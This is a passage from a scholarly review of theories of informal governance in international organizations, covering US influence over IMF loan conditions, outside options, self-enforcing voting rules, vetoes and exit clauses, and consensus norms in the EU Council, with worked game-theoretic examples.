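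He tested this with the Fund's records on the 96 countries that had programs between 1992 and 2002. He sorted conditions into 19 types, such as limits on short-term debt, banking reform and privatization, and counted how many types applied when a program began, came up for review or reached a payment date. The count is meant to measure how much of a government's policy the Fund was trying to influence. A simple tally of conditions would be misleading because some programs list many small ones, as Ukraine's 1998 program did with its 227 requirements.

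In an average month, six types of condition were due to be tested at the next review, and in about two-thirds of months the number was between two and ten. Stone left out the steps that borrowers must take before the board approves a loan, so the study cannot show whether American influence softened those as well.

In the first stage of the analysis, Stone estimated which governments get a program. A program requires both a government that wants one and a Fund that is willing to lend, and when there is no program, the records do not show which side was reluctant. Stone used a statistical model that separates the two decisions by assuming that some factors affect only one of them. For example, he assumed that a recent election affects only a government's willingness to apply, while US aid affects only the Fund's willingness to lend. Recipients of US aid were 39 percent more likely to have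 a program approved. Aid from other rich countries made no discernible difference.

The second stage covered the conditions themselves. Countries that received more US aid had fewer types of condition, but only if they were at least as financially vulnerable as the average borrower. That meant spending at least 18 percent of export earnings on debt payments, having at least 10 percent of their debt in short-term loans, and trading goods and services worth at least two-thirds of their national income. For a highly vulnerable country with a capable administration, one standard deviation more US aid was associated with a third fewer types of condition, or about four instead of six in a program of average breadth.

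Among the least vulnerable borrowers, aid seemed to have the opposite effect. The same increase in aid was associated with about 20 percent more types of condition when the borrower also had a weak administration. Stone suggests that the Fund may have used the chance to impose stricter programs while the US wasn't intervening, but few programs fall into this group.

Financial vulnerability had no effect on loan conditions for countries that received no US aid. This is evidence against the common complaint that the Fund's staff take advantage of desperate governments, and it is also the best evidence for Stone's account. American allies might get easier terms for many reasons, such as being richer or better run, and Stone controls for several of them. But it is hard to see why these advantages would matter only when an ally was short of money.

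Some of the other results are less supportive. Stone found that how often a country voted with the United States at the UN had no clear effect on approval or on conditions. If aid and UN votes both measure friendship with the US, both should matter, although aid may better indicate which countries the US government thinks are important. The estimated difference between strong and weak administrations is also too imprecise to rule out chance.

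A more basic limitation is that Stone infers American intervention from a pattern in the data. The results would look the same if the Fund's staff guessed what Washington wanted and wrote lenient programs without being asked. The US would have influence either way, but only intervention would require effort or goodwill.

The study also tests the exceptions more directly than the reason for them. It does not measure how good the American outside option was, and that option had limits. Stone says that in an emergency the Fund could raise more money and act faster than the US aid agency, and could lend without a vote in Congress. After the US rescued Mexico in 1995, Congress restricted the Treasury fund that had paid for the rescue. The Federal Reserve lent freely abroad in 2008 and 2009, but the president does not control it. Stone could reply that structural power depends on how much other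 states would lose if the US disengaged, and they would have lost a lot. But the loan data cannot show that this is why they let the US have its way.

The evidence also concerns a particular use of influence, in which the US got its friends exceptions from conditions that the Fund would otherwise have imposed. The other members weren't trying to stop this, and most had little reason to, so we can't tell from the results whether the same influence would work against a firmly opposed majority.

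### What interference costs

Stone thinks that by 2008 the US had intervened too often. In Russia, Ukraine, Argentina and Turkey, American pressure led the Fund to relax the enforcement of its conditions. The leniency gave unstable governments temporary relief but, in his view, ultimately caused their economic policies to fail. Other borrowers resented the political and economic favors that the US wanted in return for its help. Many countries stopped relying on the Fund and built up their own reserves of foreign currency. The Fund's income comes from the interest it charges, so with few borrowers left it announced plans to cut its payroll by 15 percent.

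The theory allows weak states this kind of exit. They could stop borrowing without giving up their membership. But the threat was temporary, because the global financial crisis soon revived demand for loans. Many poor countries also can't afford enough reserves to do without the Fund in a crisis.

### Other explanations

Stone's 2013 article introduced a journal issue whose contributors agreed that informal practices are important but disagreed about why they arise. By his account, most of them found power to be the main reason. Chwieroth, who also studied the IMF, argued that informal governance happens among its staff as well as among its member states. Kleine disputed the role of power in EU lawmaking, where she thinks informal practices help governments that face trouble at home. Morrison studied the World Bank, which had favored developing countries that sat on its board. This favoritism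 declined after reforms that the US and other donors obtained through informal influence. In that case, a strong state used its informal power to make an organization follow its standards more closely.

The theory can also seem to fit any outcome, because the intensity of US interests can be inferred from whether the US intervened. The 2008 study avoids this by specifying in advance which borrowers should benefit and when. Researchers applying the theory to a new organization would need to do something similar, such as deciding which issues a leading state considers vital before seeing how it behaves.

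*The Limits of Expertise in International Organizations* (Malis, Rosendorff and Smith 2026) offers a newer model in which the organization's staff play a larger part. The organization finances projects that have development value for all its members and private geopolitical value for the most powerful one. The staff know more about the projects than the members do, and they bias their recommendations toward the powerful state even though their own goals differ. This would explain how American allies could get easier terms without anyone in Washington intervening.

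In this model, greater expertise limits the bias and makes extra votes less valuable to the powerful state. But Malis and colleagues find that all members will take part only if the staff are not "too good" at their job. Similarly, the weak states in Stone's account accept some interference to keep the strong state involved. Malis and colleagues' model is theoretical, so it can't show how much of the pattern in the IMF data comes from staff who anticipate American wishes.

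### When everyone has an alternative

Verdier (2015), in *The dilemma of informal governance with outside option as solution*, objects that Stone's argument works only for a superpower. Stone treats informality as a way for the strongest state to set aside rules that the others follow, so his argument can't explain why countries of similar strength so often cooperate without binding commitments. Verdier uses "informal" in a different sense from Stone, to mean agreements that are vague, not legally binding and not enforced by a third party.

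Such agreements are vulnerable to cheating. In Verdier's model, two countries meet repeatedly, and in each round chance determines which of them should give way. Suppose the country that gives way loses 1 and the other gains 4, and each country's turn to give way comes up half the time. If both cooperate, each averages (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 per round. A country that never gives way while its partner keeps cooperating averages 2. A treaty deters this because the partner can retaliate, but an informal agreement has no agreed punishment.

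Some countries gain even when they give way, and Verdier calls them harmony types. If a harmony type has only one possible partner, that partner can exploit it indefinitely, because being exploited is still better than nothing. If it has another potential partner, it can switch as soon as the first one cheats. The cheater then has to find a new partner, who may be less cooperative. Suppose the cheater expects only 1 per round from a stranger. Cheating saves it 1 today but loses it 0.5 in every later round, so a patient country will cooperate.

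Outside options can sustain informal cooperation only when a country gives up fairly little by giving way. If it gives up a lot, it will do better by cheating and moving from partner to partner. Verdier uses this to define "like-minded" countries as either harmony types or countries whose temptation to cheat is weak enough that the risk of losing a good partner deters them.

An unequal distribution of alternatives can strengthen cooperation or destroy it. If only the harmony type can go elsewhere, even countries with higher costs will cooperate, because their partner might otherwise abandon them for good. But a state that can dictate terms may be tempted to take all the gains, which drives the others away. Stone sees the same danger when a strong state interferes too often.

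Verdier looks for evidence in the history of security agreements. He reasons that great powers have more potential partners when the world isn't divided into fixed camps, so they should rely more on informal agreements then. After 1815 the five main European powers managed crises through occasional meetings, without a charter or a secretariat. If one fell out with another, it could turn to the other three. By 1907 they had divided into two blocs with detailed alliance treaties, and none had an alternative partner left. By the mid-1950s, about 50 countries had signed formal defense agreements with the US or the Soviet Union. After the Cold War, governments made more use of loose arrangements such as the Proliferation Security Initiative of 2003, through which states cooperate to intercept shipments of weapons of mass destruction.

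Peace treaties have always been formal, whether or not the great powers were divided into camps. This fits the model because one country's territorial gain is another's loss, and the temptation to cheat is strong. More recent figures on informality in general are also consistent with the model. Abbott and Biersteker report in *Informal Governance in World Politics* that the number of informal institutions has grown rapidly since the 1990s, both in absolute terms and relative to formal organizations.

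The historical evidence is only suggestive, because much else changed between these periods. After the Cold War, for example, governments also turned to problems such as terrorism and weapons smuggling, which may suit informal agreements better than arms control does. The causation could also run the other way. Verdier notes that Fang and Ramsay think the rigid alliances before 1914 made new partners harder to find, whereas he thinks countries signed the formal treaties because they had already run out of partners.

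Since 1990, American dominance has coincided with the end of the two blocs, so the growth of informal cooperation could support either Stone or Verdier. The period after 1815 is a better test of Verdier's claim that informality doesn't need a superpower, because five European powers of comparable rank ran the system then. Stone argues that deep cooperation among several strong states requires formal rules. The European powers were attempting much more modest cooperation, mainly to preserve a settlement that all five already accepted, so the period is less of a problem for him than it may seem.

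## The view that voting rules bind when they fit what states will obey

An international organization usually can't make a government carry out a decision that the government voted against. Voeten and Stone explain how strong states use this freedom to get more than their votes would give them. But governments also spend months arguing about voting rules, which suggests that the rules have some effect. A third group of scholars argues that a government chooses to obey a vote it has lost when future cooperation is worth more to it than getting its way today, and that a voting rule lasts if it leads only to decisions that members will obey on those terms.

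### Why a government obeys a vote it has lost

Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, model a group of governments that face a long series of decisions on whether to act together, such as by going to war or adopting a common currency. The action works only if every member takes part. The governments choose a voting rule before any of them knows which side of future issues it will be on. For each decision, each member privately learns whether it would gain or lose, and then they vote.

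Suppose there are three members, and on each issue each member is equally likely to gain 10 or lose 10 if the group acts. When exactly two members favor acting, the group gains 10 + 10 − 10 = 10, so the best rule would be a majority of two if members always obeyed. All three favor acting one time in eight, and exactly two do three times in eight, so majority rule gives an average gain of 2.5 per member per decision. Unanimity gives 1.25, because the group acts only when all three agree.

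An outvoted member saves 10 by refusing to take part. The others then stop cooperating, so it gives up the 2.5 per round that it could have expected from then on. Let *d*, the discount factor, be what a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth today. All later rounds together are worth *d* + *d*² + *d*³ and so on, which adds up to *d*/(1 − *d*), times 2.5. The member obeys if

10 ≤ 2.5 × *d*/(1 − *d*)

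In general, a member obeys when what it would save by refusing today is no more than its average gain per round times *d*/(1 − *d*). A patient member with a *d* of 0.9 values future cooperation at 22.5, so it obeys. An impatient member with a *d* of 0.7 values it at only 5.8, so it refuses. The two sides are equal when *d* is 0.8.

Maggi and Morelli give every member the same discount factor. If two of the three members were patient and one was not, majority rule would still fail the first time the impatient member lost a vote, because the action requires all three to take part.

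The discount factor reflects not only how much a government values the future but also how often the organization makes decisions and how likely the government is to be in office for the next one. A government with a *d* of 0.9 and a 20 percent chance of falling before the next vote has an effective *d* of 0.72, too low for it to obey. Majority voting should therefore be more common in organizations that make decisions often and among stable governments.

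Nobody enforces the result of a vote in this model, but members still need the vote to learn whether an action is worthwhile, because they can't see each other's gains and losses. They can vote honestly because the others punish them only for refusing to act, not for voting against the action.

### When unanimity is the best rule available

Unanimity needs no enforcement because no member ever has to act against its own interest. Maggi and Morelli prove that above a critical discount factor, the best rule that members will obey is the majority rule they would choose if someone could enforce it. Below that level, the best rule is unanimity. A compromise between the two is never best. Raising the required majority from 60 to 80 percent, for example, doesn't change what an outvoted member gains by refusing to comply, and it makes the organization less valuable by blocking worthwhile proposals.

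A two-thirds rule can still make sense. If each opponent loses twice as much as each supporter gains, an action is worthwhile only when at least two-thirds of the members favor it. In the model, this is the reason to require a large majority, not that reluctant members will obey more readily.

The same reasoning explains why an organization may use different voting rules for different subjects. A member with a *d* of 0.9 will accept a loss of 10 to keep cooperation worth 22.5, but it won't accept a loss of 30 on a rare and sensitive issue. Members therefore do best when they decide sensitive issues unanimously and routine ones by majority, which is roughly what the EU does.

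In the model, governments that usually agree are more likely than others to use majority voting, because they gain more from the organization and would lose more by wrecking it. In the three-member example, if the average gain rose from 2.5 to 4, a *d* of about 0.71 would be enough to sustain majority voting.

Paying outvoted members also makes them more willing to obey. Suppose the two winners each pay the outvoted member 2.5. That member then saves only 5 by refusing, so it obeys even with a *d* of 0.7. The winners have to pay after the member acts, because a member that already had the money could still refuse. But if members care too little about the future, the winners won't pay either, and unanimity is again the best they can do.

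Maggi and Morelli illustrate their results with examples and do not test them statistically. One majority rule that failed was in the European Community, the EU's predecessor. Its founding treaty provided for majority voting from 1965, after several years of unanimity. As Slapin (2011) recounts in *Veto Power*, French President Charles de Gaulle responded by boycotting the Council of Ministers and threatening to withdraw. In 1966 he secured a national veto on issues of "vital importance," and majority voting mattered very little until the Single European Act of 1986, even though the written rule had not changed. This fits the model well, but it could also be a case of a strong state setting aside a rule it disliked, much as Stone would expect.

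Maggi and Morelli predict that organizations will sometimes move from unanimity to majority voting as they admit members, but never back. They cite the EU and the International Standards Organization, which made the change in the 1970s. The 1966 compromise shows that a move away from unanimity can fail, though it isn't quite a counterexample, since majority voting had barely begun.

### A veto or a threat to leave

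A government that dislikes a proposal can block it from inside the organization or threaten to leave. Slapin studies when each tactic works by modeling a negotiation between a state that wants large changes to a treaty (the reformer) and one that wants small changes (the laggard).

 

Suppose possible treaties lie on a line from 0 to 1, with the existing treaty at 0. The laggard prefers 0.2, and the reformer, which makes the proposal, prefers 0.7. If the laggard has a veto, the reformer proposes 0.4. That is as far from 0.2 as the existing treaty is, so the laggard is just willing to accept. Measured by distance from each state's preferred point, the laggard loses 0.2 and the reformer loses 0.3.

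If the laggard has no guaranteed veto, the reformer can propose 0.7 and tell it to accept or leave. If the laggard leaves, each state sets its own policy but loses reputation or benefits. The result depends on how much each state would lose.

| What the laggard loses by leaving | What the reformer loses if it leaves | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.5 | Any amount | The laggard accepts 0.7 |
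| Between 0.2 and 0.5 | More than 0.3 | The reformer gives way, and they agree on 0.4 |
| Between 0.2 and 0.5 | Less than 0.3 | The laggard leaves |
| Less than 0.2 | Any amount | The laggard leaves, unless a permanent veto is worth enough to it |

A laggard that would lose too much by leaving does worse when exit is possible, because the reformer can then threaten to exclude it. This resembles Bednar's finding that a mediocre exit option harms the government that has it.

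When the reformer has to give way, it can either concede a veto for that negotiation only or write a permanent veto into the rules and make leaving much harder for everyone. Slapin finds that it will prefer the permanent veto if it expects to be the laggard on some later issue. So in his model, a laggard can gain a veto right because it has the outside option of leaving, and it gives up an easy exit in return.

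The model probably understates the concessions a state can win when it has a very good alternative. The reformer can offer only 0.7 or 0.4, so a laggard that would lose just 0.1 by leaving usually leaves. In practice, a reformer that badly wanted to keep the laggard would offer something closer to 0.2.

Slapin illustrates the model with two British prime ministers. Harold Wilson took office in 1974, a year after Britain joined the Community, and threatened to take Britain out unless the other members renegotiated its terms. In a poll that spring, 39 percent of British respondents said membership was a bad thing and 33 percent said it was a good thing. Britain could also have gone back to the European Free Trade Association, a looser trade group. Wilson won a budget discount worth over £100 million a year and the right to import more food from Commonwealth countries.

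Instead of threatening to leave, Margaret Thatcher blocked the Community's business until the other members agreed in 1984 to refund two-thirds of Britain's net budget contribution. When she took office in 1979, about 43 percent of British trade was with other members, up from 33 percent in 1974, so leaving would have been more expensive than in 1974. Slapin thinks France and Germany gave in partly because they wanted vetoes for themselves, France over farm subsidies and Germany over monetary union.

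Both tactics worked, so the comparison doesn't show that either would have failed in the other's place. Slapin also acknowledges that nobody can measure the losses from exit precisely enough to tell when they crossed the model's thresholds.

Cases in which Britain failed are more informative. *Exit Costs, Veto Rights, and Integration* (Slapin 2007) draws on work by the political scientists Gerald Schneider and Lars-Erik Cederman, who argue that a state reluctant to integrate gains leverage only when its threat to leave is credible. They think Britain's threat was credible in 1974 but not in 1978, when Germany and France said they would go ahead with a European monetary system without Britain. Germany and France made a similar threat over the Single European Act, and Thatcher accepted majority voting on the internal market even though the treaty needed her consent. Her concession supports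 the claim that a veto is weak when the other members can exclude its holder. But it came within two years of the budget deal, so it fits poorly with Slapin's view that vetoes had become the main source of power by then.

### Small states in EU treaty negotiations

Slapin's strongest evidence comes from the negotiations that produced the 1997 Treaty of Amsterdam, which needed the consent of all 15 EU members. He recorded the members' positions on 228 proposed changes and whether each change was adopted. If size and wealth determined the results, the positions of Germany, France and Britain should predict them best. If vetoes mattered more, the best predictor should be the number of states that preferred the status quo, however small those states were.

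The number of states preferring the status quo was by far the better predictor. Weighting states by economic output, population or votes added almost nothing. On a proposal to change the voting rules in the Council, Slapin estimated that Germany moving from support to opposition would have reduced the chance of success by 4.6 percentage points, from 28.8 to 24.2 percent, and that the same move by Denmark would have reduced it by 5.4 points.

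He also estimated each state's influence while holding the others' positions constant. Sweden, whose parliament was skeptical of further integration, had the most. Germany's and Britain's positions barely predicted the outcome, and proposals that Italy supported were, if anything, less likely to succeed. France was the only large state with much influence, and its government was among the most skeptical.

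A proposal had a better than even chance of success with up to four states against it, even when states that took no position are counted as opponents. These results therefore don't show that one state could stop any change it disliked. Institutional changes were harder to pass and became almost impossible once six states objected. This looks more like an unwritten supermajority rule in which every state counted about equally than like 15 separate vetoes. The data also contradict the idea that large states simply dictated the outcome.

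The dispute over the European Commission, the EU's executive, followed the same pattern over a longer period. The five largest members each appointed two Commissioners, and the others appointed one. The large states wanted a smaller Commission, in which some countries would have no member, and voting weights in the Council that better reflected population. The small states refused both at Amsterdam. Three years later, at Nice, France made a late proposal that would have favored the large states, and Belgium and Portugal threatened to veto the treaty. The large states gave up their second Commissioners, and each small state kept its single Commissioner.

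In 2002 and 2003 the EU tried a different procedure, a convention that included members of parliaments as well as governments. Its chairman, former French President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, announced that there would be no votes and that he would decide when the members had reached consensus. The convention produced the population-based Council rule that the large states had failed to get before. French and Dutch voters rejected the resulting constitution, but the rule survived in the Lisbon Treaty, and the Council uses it for most laws today. The plan for a smaller Commission was dropped after Irish voters rejected the Lisbon Treaty in 2008, partly over the possible loss of their Commissioner. They approved the treaty in 2009, after Ireland had secured a promise that every member state would keep a Commissioner.

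Small states defended the status quo for about a decade on voting weights and for longer on the Commission. They had less influence when the procedure changed, which supports Slapin's argument that procedures matter. But formal rules didn't protect them completely, since the large states eventually got most of what they wanted on voting.

### Exit clauses as insurance

Weak states that can't get a veto may instead ask for an exit clause, a treaty provision that lets a member withdraw without breaking international law. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans argue in *Insuring the weak* that weak states demand these clauses as insurance when other members will be able to outvote them.

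Suppose membership is worth 20 to the weak members, and a majority can pass policies that benefit itself at their expense. Without an exit clause, the weak members might accept a policy that leaves them 30 worse off, because breaking the treaty would bring retaliation and damage their reputation. If they can leave freely, the majority can't take more than 20 from them without driving them out. This limit holds even if no one leaves or threatens to leave, as in Gehlbach's model.

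Daßler and colleagues' *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* analyzes organizations created between 1945 and 2014. Exit clauses appeared in 41 percent of the treaties that required unanimity, 57 percent of those with majority voting and one vote per state, and 77 percent of those with weighted votes. Exit clauses and vetoes were both more common where the founding members were more unequal in power.

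The founding of the International Monetary Fund fits this account. Western powers wanted votes that reflected their economic weight, and smaller countries worried about how a few large members might use them. An adviser to the US State Department wrote that the right to withdraw "acts as a brake" on the larger countries. More recently, according to Daßler and colleagues, eastern European countries about to join the EU successfully asked for a right to leave, after members had given up many of their vetoes.

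A correlation of this kind can have other causes. Strong founders, too, may want an exit clause in case circumstances change and the organization is no longer worth funding. The clause may also offer little protection to a country with no good alternative. The right to leave the Fund is of little use to a government that may need an emergency loan next year, because it makes leaving easier without improving the alternative.

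### Which rules survive a strong member

Maggi and Morelli assume that all members are alike, which leaves out the states that matter most to Voeten and Stone. At the end of their article, they suggest that if some members would do better than others without the organization, the others couldn't punish them as severely, so it would be harder to make them obey. The best rule might then give a veto only to these strong members. They call this an intuition and do not prove it, but it works in the three-member example.

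Suppose one of the three members can get 1.5 per round by itself. It then loses only 1 per round if cooperation ends, instead of 2.5. With a *d* of 0.9, future cooperation is worth 9 to it, but refusing to obey saves it 10, so majority rule fails even though all three members are patient.

| Rule, with *d* at 0.9 | Strong member's average gain | Each other member's average gain | Does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
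| Any two of three | 2.5 | 2.5 | No, the strong member refuses when outvoted |
| Unanimity | 1.25 | 1.25 | No, the strong member gets 1.5 alone |
| Two of three, including the strong member | 3.75 | 1.25 | Yes |

If only the strong member has a veto, the other two still obey when they lose, because future cooperation is worth 11.25 to them. But they are no better off than under unanimity, because the strong member gets the whole benefit of the more flexible rule. The other two have to accept this to keep the strong member in the organization.

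The model is therefore compatible with the outside-option account and explains which voting rules can last when a member has a good alternative. The vetoes of the Security Council's permanent members and of the United States at the IMF look like rules of this kind. The unwritten exchange Stone describes, in which the strong state may occasionally override the normal procedure, addresses the same problem. Daßler and colleagues similarly suggest giving both declining and rising powers special veto rights to keep them involved.

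Slapin's evidence is also compatible with Voeten's model. At Amsterdam, the large states wanted to change the EU's own rules. No state could do this alone, so the large states had no outside option and a small state's veto was effective. In climate policy in the 1990s, by contrast, the objector was a strong state. The United States preferred the status quo to the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty limiting greenhouse gas emissions, but its refusal only kept it out of the limits and did not stop the other countries from adopting them.

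The best evidence for this third view would be a case in which a strong state had a good alternative, lost an important vote and obeyed anyway. The Amsterdam data show states preventing change, and the exit-clause study shows what founders wrote into treaties, but neither shows a strong state obeying after losing a vote.

It is also unclear who would punish a strong state that disobeyed. In the basic model, disobedience ends cooperation for everyone, so the members would be tempted to forgive the offender and start again. Maggi and Morelli suggest expelling the offender instead. The remaining members would lose little if it were much like the others, but far more if its participation made the organization worthwhile, so a strong state has less reason to fear expulsion.

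In Maggi and Morelli's model, unlike Voeten's, a single state can defeat an action that most members want by refusing to take part, because they assume the action needs everyone. They also consider actions that benefit only those who join. When members are too impatient to obey a majority, a "coalition of the willing" can still take such an action if enough members favor it. Britain stayed out of the euro, for example, but could not stop other EU members from adopting it.

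## The view that consensus rests on norms, not power

By 1965, the European Community's founding treaty let its Council of Ministers decide by majority under 88 provisions. In its first eight years the Council adopted more than 500 decisions and overrode a minority on no more than ten of them. The political scientist Mareike Kleine takes these figures from German government files in *Informal Governance in the European Union* (2013). Stone would explain such restraint as a concession to the strongest members. Kleine thinks members avoid outvoting any government, large or small, that a decision would put in serious trouble at home, because each expects to need the same treatment in the future.

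### The empty chair

Walter Hallstein was president of the European Commission, which drafts the Community's laws. In 1965 he broke with custom by announcing a proposal to the European Parliament before consulting the governments. The proposal tied agricultural funding that France wanted to an increase in the Parliament's power that France opposed. De Gaulle withdrew France's senior representatives from the Council and demanded a veto for any country that considered its "very important interests" to be at stake.

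The other five governments were baffled, because the Council hardly ever voted anyway. "We simply usually negotiate until we have reached consensus," German Foreign Ministry officials wrote at the time. All six governments agreed that a majority should never override a country's important interests, but they disagreed about who should decide when such an interest was at stake. France wanted each government to judge for itself, and the others wanted to judge collectively. The Dutch foreign minister, Joseph Luns, warned that a written veto would make it harder for governments to resist domestic groups demanding its use over trivial matters.

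The Luxembourg compromise of January 1966 brought France back to the Council without giving de Gaulle a legal veto. France recorded its view that talks must continue until everyone agreed. The other five promised only to look for agreement within a reasonable time, and all six noted that they differed about what should happen if they failed to agree. Slapin, like many others, blames the compromise for the long delay in majority voting, but on Kleine's evidence the habit of consensus was older than the compromise.

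### How often governments used the informal veto

Nobody knows how often governments invoked the compromise. Neither the British government nor the Council's secretariat kept a formal count, according to the British parliamentary record in Hansard's *HL Deb 11 February 1999 vol 597 cc36-7WA* (1999). In Hansard's *HC Deb 05 February 1986 vol 91 c178W* (1986), a minister explained that a count would be difficult because the Council had often put off decisions when a member objected, and it was impossible to separate formal uses of the compromise from tacit ones.

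*The Luxembourg Compromise (January 1966)*, published by CVCE, a research center on European integration, describes how governments used the veto frequently, sometimes over minor issues, until unanimity became the normal procedure. Kleine finds that the Council kept voting after 1966 on questions of average importance, mostly in agriculture. In both accounts, the Council seldom voted, but they differ over whether members avoided votes because they feared a veto or would have avoided them anyway.

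Britain formally invoked the compromise twice, with different results, as Hansard's *HL Deb 02 March 1999 vol 597 cc171-2WA* (1999) recounts. In July 1978 it refused to accept a majority decision on fishing agreements with Sweden and the Faroe Islands, and the German minister in the chair did not push for a vote. In May 1982 it tried to block that year's farm prices because of their effect on its contribution to the Community budget. Some governments replied that the compromise protected only interests directly related to the subject under discussion. The Belgian chair called a vote, and Britain lost. Britain was about as powerful in 1982 as in 1978, so its size doesn't explain the difference, but the other governments' opinion of its claim might.

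The 1982 vote did not end the practice. In June 1985 Germany invoked the compromise over cereal prices, several governments refused to vote, and the Council did not adopt the decision, according to DORIE's *Conseil agriculture* (1985), an entry in an EU document archive. But majority votes were becoming more common even before the Single European Act took effect in 1987. Jean-Louis Dewost, the Council's legal adviser, counted about ten in 1980, forty in 1984 and almost eighty in 1986. The share of decisions that the Council took by majority vote then fell from 15 percent in 1987 to 9 percent in 1989. Most decisions still passed by consensus after the informal veto faded, which is hard to explain if the veto had been the reason for consensus.

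### Telling real hardship from false claims

In Kleine's account, governments can't always foresee who will lose from a common rule. An EU regulation on light bulbs, for example, might suddenly mobilize manufacturers who press their government so hard that it delays the law or defies it. Open defiance would make everyone's commitments less reliable, so the other governments would rather soften the law. They have less need to do this in agriculture, where they know in advance who will object and where they vote more often. In 1994 about a quarter of the decisions open to majority voting drew a negative vote or an abstention, and almost half of these concerned agriculture or fisheries.

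Kleine treats the farm votes as evidence against power-based theories, because agriculture matters greatly to a large member state. But Stone also expects formal rules to prevail where the leading state's interests are predictable. The contrast between agriculture and other subjects therefore does little to show which theory is right.

Sparing governments in trouble gives every government a reason to claim that it is in trouble. Kleine's book chapter on this problem, *Knowing the Limits*, compares it to car insurance, which can tempt drivers to be careless or to fake an accident. Insurers make customers pay part of each claim, but governments can't set a suitable penalty in advance for troubles they can't foresee. Insurers also send experts to inspect the damage. A court could not do this for governments, because its authority depends on applying the law consistently, and sparing a government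 is a political exception.

Kleine argues that the government holding the Council's presidency judges whether a member's hardship is real. The presidency passes to a different member every six months, and its holder talks to reluctant governments, drafts compromises and decides whether to call a vote. Its judgment is believable when it wants the proposal to pass, because it would then probably recommend a concession only if it thought the hardship was real. If it dislikes the proposal, the others learn nothing from its recommendation.

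One of her cases is a 1997 proposal to make carmakers take back and recycle old vehicles. Germany supported it and promised to get it adopted during its presidency in 1999. Then the head of Volkswagen complained to Chancellor Gerhard Schröder, who told his environment minister, the chair of the meeting, to postpone the decision. The other governments were furious. They threatened to overturn the chair's ruling if he called a vote to block the proposal, something they had never done before. Germany got a delay, but within three weeks of taking over, the Finnish presidency had assembled a majority that left Germany, the Community's largest member, in the minority.

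Britain fared better over a 1990 proposal to regulate rest periods, night work and shift work across the Community. During the negotiations France demanded a 48-hour limit on the working week. About 42 percent of British men worked longer than that, compared with 23 percent in the Community as a whole. Luxembourg, which held the presidency and wanted the directive, said it was prepared to outvote Britain. Britain then offered to let the others help assess what the rules would cost its employers, and Luxembourg passed the question to expert committees. Late in 1991, as opposition in Britain grew, the Dutch presidency also decided not to force a vote, although it largely favored the proposal. The Council finally adopted the directive in 1993, with a clause letting governments allow workers to agree to longer hours.

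### Favors in repeated voting

Committee members can also have selfish reasons to vote against their own preferences. In *A Model of Repeated Collective Decisions* (Macé and Treibich 2023), three members vote on an endless series of proposals. Type A proposals give the members payoffs of 5, 1 and -3, and type B proposals give them 5, -1 and -1. Who receives which payoff is random each time. Both types are worth passing because the members gain 3 in total, or 1 each on average.

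If everyone votes only for what helps them today, type A passes by two votes to one and type B fails by the same margin. When the two types are equally common, members then average 0.5 per round, but they would average 1 if they passed everything. A member who would lose 1 from a type B proposal may therefore vote for it, provided that the others will do the same when their turn comes and that a refusal would end the practice. Using the discount factor *d* from Maggi and Morelli's model, it votes yes if

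1 ≤ 0.5 × *d*/(1 − *d*)

This holds when *d* is at least 0.67. The members don't need to strike a bargain, since each can see that the arrangement is worth keeping.

With a *d* of 0.9, keeping the practice alive is worth 4.5 to each member. That outweighs the 3 that one member loses from type A, so every proposal can pass unanimously under a majority rule. The unanimity depends on Macé and Treibich's assumption that members vote as if their own vote were decisive. Otherwise that member would gain nothing by voting yes, because the two who favor type A can pass it themselves.

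The model also gives a reason to choose unanimity as the formal rule. Suppose that 80 percent of proposals are of type A and *d* is 0.8. Under majority rule, members would still average 0.8 if the practice broke down, so keeping it is worth only 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, too little for anyone to accept a loss of 1. Under unanimity, nothing would pass after a breakdown, so keeping the practice is worth 4, and a member will accept a loss of 3. By similar reasoning, Macé and Treibich find that committees whose members disagree more can produce more unanimous votes, because a breakdown would hurt them more. A record of unanimous votes is thus weak evidence that members agree.

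Macé and Treibich assume that the members are alike. If one of them could get 0.9 per round by itself after a breakdown, it would gain only 0.1 per round from the practice. Even with a *d* of 0.9, those future gains are worth only 0.9, so it would not accept a loss of 1 to keep them. The other two would still have reason to do favors that the strong member does not return. An exchange of favors can therefore sustain consensus and still reflect unequal power.

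### Consensus as a cover for power

The World Trade Organization and its predecessor, the GATT, also decide by consensus. In a 2002 article, the legal scholar Richard Steinberg argued that power shaped these decisions, and that the US and the European Community accepted a rule of formal equality because they could get their way without breaking it. They negotiated with each other first, brought in a few more governments at a time, and then presented the full membership with a package that was hard to refuse.

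Steinberg's main example is the end of the Uruguay Round, the trade talks that created the WTO. Many developing countries had resisted its rules on patents and on trade in services. The US and the European Community put everything into a single package, joined the new organization, and withdrew from the old agreement. A country that rejected the package would have lost its guaranteed access to the two largest markets in the world. The developing countries signed without anyone having to outvote them. In his account, consensus protects a weak state only if it can bear the consequences of objecting.

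Stone accepts that Kleine found no sign that deference in the EU depends on a state's resources. He suggests this is because she studied routine laws, in which most governments had little at stake, and that she might have found something different in the eurozone's bailouts, which involved important German interests. In July 2015, for example, 61 percent of Greek voters rejected the terms creditors had offered for further loans. The vote was very strong evidence that the government was in trouble at home, but about a week later it accepted terms at least as strict, because otherwise it would probably have had to leave the euro. Greece was asking for other countries' money, though, which is a bigger favor than an exemption from a recycling law.

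### Whom the members spare

If the norm explains consensus, members should accommodate small states with few alternatives as often as large states whose trouble at home is equally serious. If power explains it, they should accommodate the large states more often. A good test would compare how often each group's requests for special treatment succeeded. Counting lost votes is not enough, because a government that expects to lose may settle for a small change and vote yes.

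Nobody seems to have tested whether states without a formal veto are treated as generously when they are weak as when they are powerful. Kleine's two detailed cases both concern requests from large states, Germany and Britain. They show that other members sometimes refuse a powerful state, but not that those members are as generous to a weak one. Slapin found that small states did well in the Amsterdam negotiations, but each of them had a formal veto.

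Voting figures show that consensus has lasted. Between 1994 and 2001, governments used majority voting in 19 percent of the cases in which they could have. From 2004 to 2006, after ten more countries had joined, they overruled a minority in about 10 percent, usually a single government or a small group. Large states also lose votes. The political scientists Simon Hix and Sara Hagemann found that Britain was on the losing side in about 12 percent of votes from 2009 to 2015, more than any other member. In January 2026 the Council approved a trade agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur, although France, Poland, Austria, Hungary and Ireland opposed it and French and Polish farmers had protested against it.

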